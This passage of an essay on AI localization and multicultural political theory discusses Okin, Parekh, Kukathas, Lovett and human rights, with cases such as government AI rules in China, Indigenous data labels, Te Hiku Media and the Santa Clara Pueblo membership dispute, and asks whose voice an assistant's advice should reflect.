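That last claim has some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), the political theorist Cécile Laborde argued that France's ban on headscarves in state schools encouraged parents to move their daughters to religious schools, where they would meet fewer people with other views. Parekh's argument is therefore strong against making reform a condition of recognition, but much weaker against asking the young women, because asking threatens nobody's rights.

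According to Okin's reply, the literary theorist Homi Bhabha suspected that even this was a way to "divide and rule". His more useful observation, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, is that liberal outsiders often picture minorities as guardians of an unchanging tradition, much as those minorities' patriarchal elders do. A model that learned about a community from outsiders could easily repeat the elders' view. If it tells a user "In your culture, a younger sibling doesn't refuse", it takes the brother's side, even though it sounds respectful.

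The philosopher Will Kymlicka defended group rights differently, arguing that a culture gives its members meaningful options. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, complained that such defences tell a "sunny liberation story" and leave out how culture restricts people. Both effects can come from one custom. The expectation that relatives help each other gives the nephew a chance at a job and takes away some of the user's freedom to say no.

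A developer could follow Okin's method without ignoring Parekh's warning. Interviewers would speak to each person in private, record their answers, age, sex and position in the family, and keep any disagreements. If the interviews found that most older people in the town expect the favour and many younger ones resent it, the assistant could tell the user so.

### When a government speaks for the culture

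Governments make the same kind of claim on behalf of whole countries. An article of the UN convention on discrimination against women requires equal rights in marriage and divorce. Okin lists India, Bangladesh, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and Israel among the states that entered reservations, and notes that most states objecting to this article cited religious law. In one Indian case, the Supreme Court ordered a successful lawyer to support the Muslim wife he had divorced after 40 years. Many Muslims protested that the court had no right to interpret their law, and in 1986 the government passed an act that Okin describes as overturning the judgment. The government had listened to the part of the community that protested, which did not necessarily speak for the women the law affected. In 2001 the court interpreted the act more favorably to divorced women.

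Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that incites the subversion of state power. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, journalists found that it declined to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, even with users abroad. Localization under these rules imposes the government's view of politics and history. It also hides evidence of whether the public shares that view, because users can't learn how common dissent is from a model that can't discuss it.

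A government can also misrepresent its citizens by not asking them. Wein (2026) observes in *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology* that African governments are writing national AI strategies with little public input, including in Kenya, whose constitution requires public participation. Wein wants researchers to measure citizens' moral preferences first. IDinsight, which published the piece, does this kind of research and could benefit from the recommendation, but one of Wein's examples supports it well. When Kenyan researchers tested moral foundations theory, they found that it left out a part of morality centred on community. A developer who used the theory's five foundations to steer a model, as the team behind the "Moral Vector" did, would have no steering direction for that part, which may matter most to some Kenyans.

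Surveys would make it harder for a government to invent a national opinion. But a majority can want something cruel, so even an accurate survey wouldn't settle how a model should treat the majority's opinion.

### Giving communities control

Developers could let communities make some decisions themselves instead of only consulting them. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2019 CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) apply this idea to data about Indigenous peoples by giving those peoples a say in how others collect and use it. But following the principles is voluntary, and an archive or company's agreement to follow them doesn't show that anyone has benefited.

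Local Contexts, an organization that supports Indigenous communities' control of their heritage and data, provides labels that a community can attach to recordings, photographs or datasets to explain how people should treat them. One label indicates that only women should have access to the material, and another that people should use it only at a certain time of year. The community writes the explanation and can change it. The US Library of Congress, for example, displays labels that the Passamaquoddy people wrote for recordings made in 1890. The labels have no legal force, and a library's use of them is evidence that it recognizes the community's guidance, but not that listeners follow it.

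A label of this kind turns a moral claim, such as "It would be wrong for a man to hear this song," into data that software can read, and a developer could quickly filter a training set by it. The label is better than most data fields because the people it concerns wrote it and it comes with their reasons. But a web crawler may copy the recording without the label, and a filter may act on the label without anyone having read the explanation. Okin would also ask which members of the community chose the wording.

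Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster run by Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, goes further by controlling the technology as well. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud and collected more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days. It used them to build speech recognition for the Māori language, and it decides who may use the recordings and for what. This is the best evidence that a community can keep control of its data and still produce something that works. But it controls only its own archive, and OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on Māori speech gathered from the web. Norms would be even harder to protect, because anyone who has lived in a town can describe its customs.

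Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, would extend community control to how models behave. In a published conversation on SayIt, Tang argued that a few large companies can't anticipate local needs with "context-free rules", just as voters choosing among eight candidates every four years can't respond to every new issue. Tang wants each community to be able to steer its own model towards its own norms. This would give communities more power than the CARE principles or the labels do, but Tang reported no results. It also makes Okin's question urgent, because whoever controls the model in a town's name could change the advice that everyone there receives.

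### Four tests for overriding a norm

Philosophers have proposed several tests for when a group's norms should give way. They mostly had states in mind, which can fine people, imprison them or withdraw rights from a group. An assistant has less drastic choices, since it can follow a norm, mention it, argue against it or decline to help. Telling a user that many people resent a custom doesn't force anyone to act, so an assistant needs less justification for saying so than a state needs for banning the custom. The assistant needs more justification when its advice would harm someone other than the user.

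Harm to outsiders is the least demanding test. Parekh attributes a version of it to Michael Oakeshott and John Gray, who would leave a group alone as long as it doesn't murder people, stir up hatred against outsiders or live at their expense. Giving a job as a favour fails this test at a ministry that fills posts by open competition, because rival applicants lose a fair chance. A family that relies on favours is also free-riding to some extent, since it still wants the hospital to choose surgeons on merit. The favour passes at a family restaurant, because no stranger had a claim to the cook's job.

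This test doesn't protect people inside the group, which is why Okin listened for dissent. Every norm has dissenters, including the norm of impartial hiring, so dissent can't be decisive by itself, and it matters more who objects. If the complaints come mainly from people the custom harms, such as nieces who never get a referral, they should count against it more than the approval of the uncles who run it counts in its favor. An assistant that hears only from the user can't judge well who objects, so it depends on somebody having done the interviews.

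The political theorist Chandran Kukathas puts most weight on the freedom to leave. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) explains that what this freedom means in practice depends on the group, the society outside it, and the position of the person who wants to go. The user can delete the hometown association's app in a few seconds, but leaving the town would be much harder, and nobody can stop being a sibling. Okin thought that people without the means to leave aren't really free to do so, while Kukathas denies that a right of exit requires such means. Okin's view is the better one for an assistant, because advice is bad if it ignores what the user would lose by leaving. The freedom to leave also doesn't help the rival applicants, who were never in the family.

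The political theorist Frank Lovett starts from the view that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if they never do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett wouldn't accommodate practices that directly involve such domination, but would accommodate others when doing so reduces it. A nephew who owes his post to the user, and could lose it if they quarrelled, is in a weak position however kind the user is. This is a reason to prefer a referral that gets him an interview over one that makes his job depend on the user's goodwill.

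Human rights give the most definite answers. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, trace the right to take part in cultural life to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a later UN covenant, and hold that equality, non-discrimination and human dignity limit it. Those limits directly rule out the demand to dismiss a woman for her caste, whereas Kazeev and Phan's floor rules it out only where the law forbids the dismissal. The Declaration also gives everyone equal access to public service in their country, which counts against the favour at the ministry but doesn't apply to the restaurant.

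But Okin points out that the Declaration protects people mainly against the state, whereas the men who hurt women are often their husbands, boyfriends or fathers. It also protects the privacy and honour of the family, which a father can invoke against his daughter. A developer who used it as the only test would have little guidance on cases where one relative pressures another, which is the user's problem with the brother.

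### A harder case

The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico, denied membership to the children of women who married outside the group but not to the children of men who did. Julia Martinez, a member whose husband was Navajo, challenged the rule on behalf of herself and her daughter. Her children lived on the Pueblo's land, but they couldn't vote in its elections and had no right to stay there after her death. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that the federal courts couldn't hear her claim, largely because the Pueblo governs itself.

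Suppose the Pueblo had steered its own assistant towards its norms, as Tang suggests, and a woman in the same position as Martinez asked it for help. Checking whether the rule harms outsiders wouldn't resolve the matter, because the rule itself determines who is an outsider. Neither would her freedom to leave, since she wants her children to be able to stay. The people the rule disadvantages clearly object to it. Human rights support both sides, because the UN declaration on Indigenous peoples recognizes their right to determine their own membership by their customs but also guarantees its rights equally to men and women. The guarantee of equality favours the mother, but it doesn't settle whether an outside court or company should enforce it against a people whose self-government outsiders have spent centuries taking away.

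The Pueblo considered such cases one by one until it adopted the rule in 1939. An assistant that described the rule as an ancient custom would be wrong and would make it harder for her to object.

An assistant can help her without its developer deciding who belongs to the Pueblo. The system of overlapping authorities that Leibo and colleagues favour would leave that decision to the Pueblo, and the assistant should tell her that the rule excludes her children. It can also tell her when the rule began and who has opposed it, and help her write to the council. If the council instructed the assistant to refuse that help, the developer should overrule the instruction, because the right to decide who is a member doesn't include a right to stop members from arguing about it.
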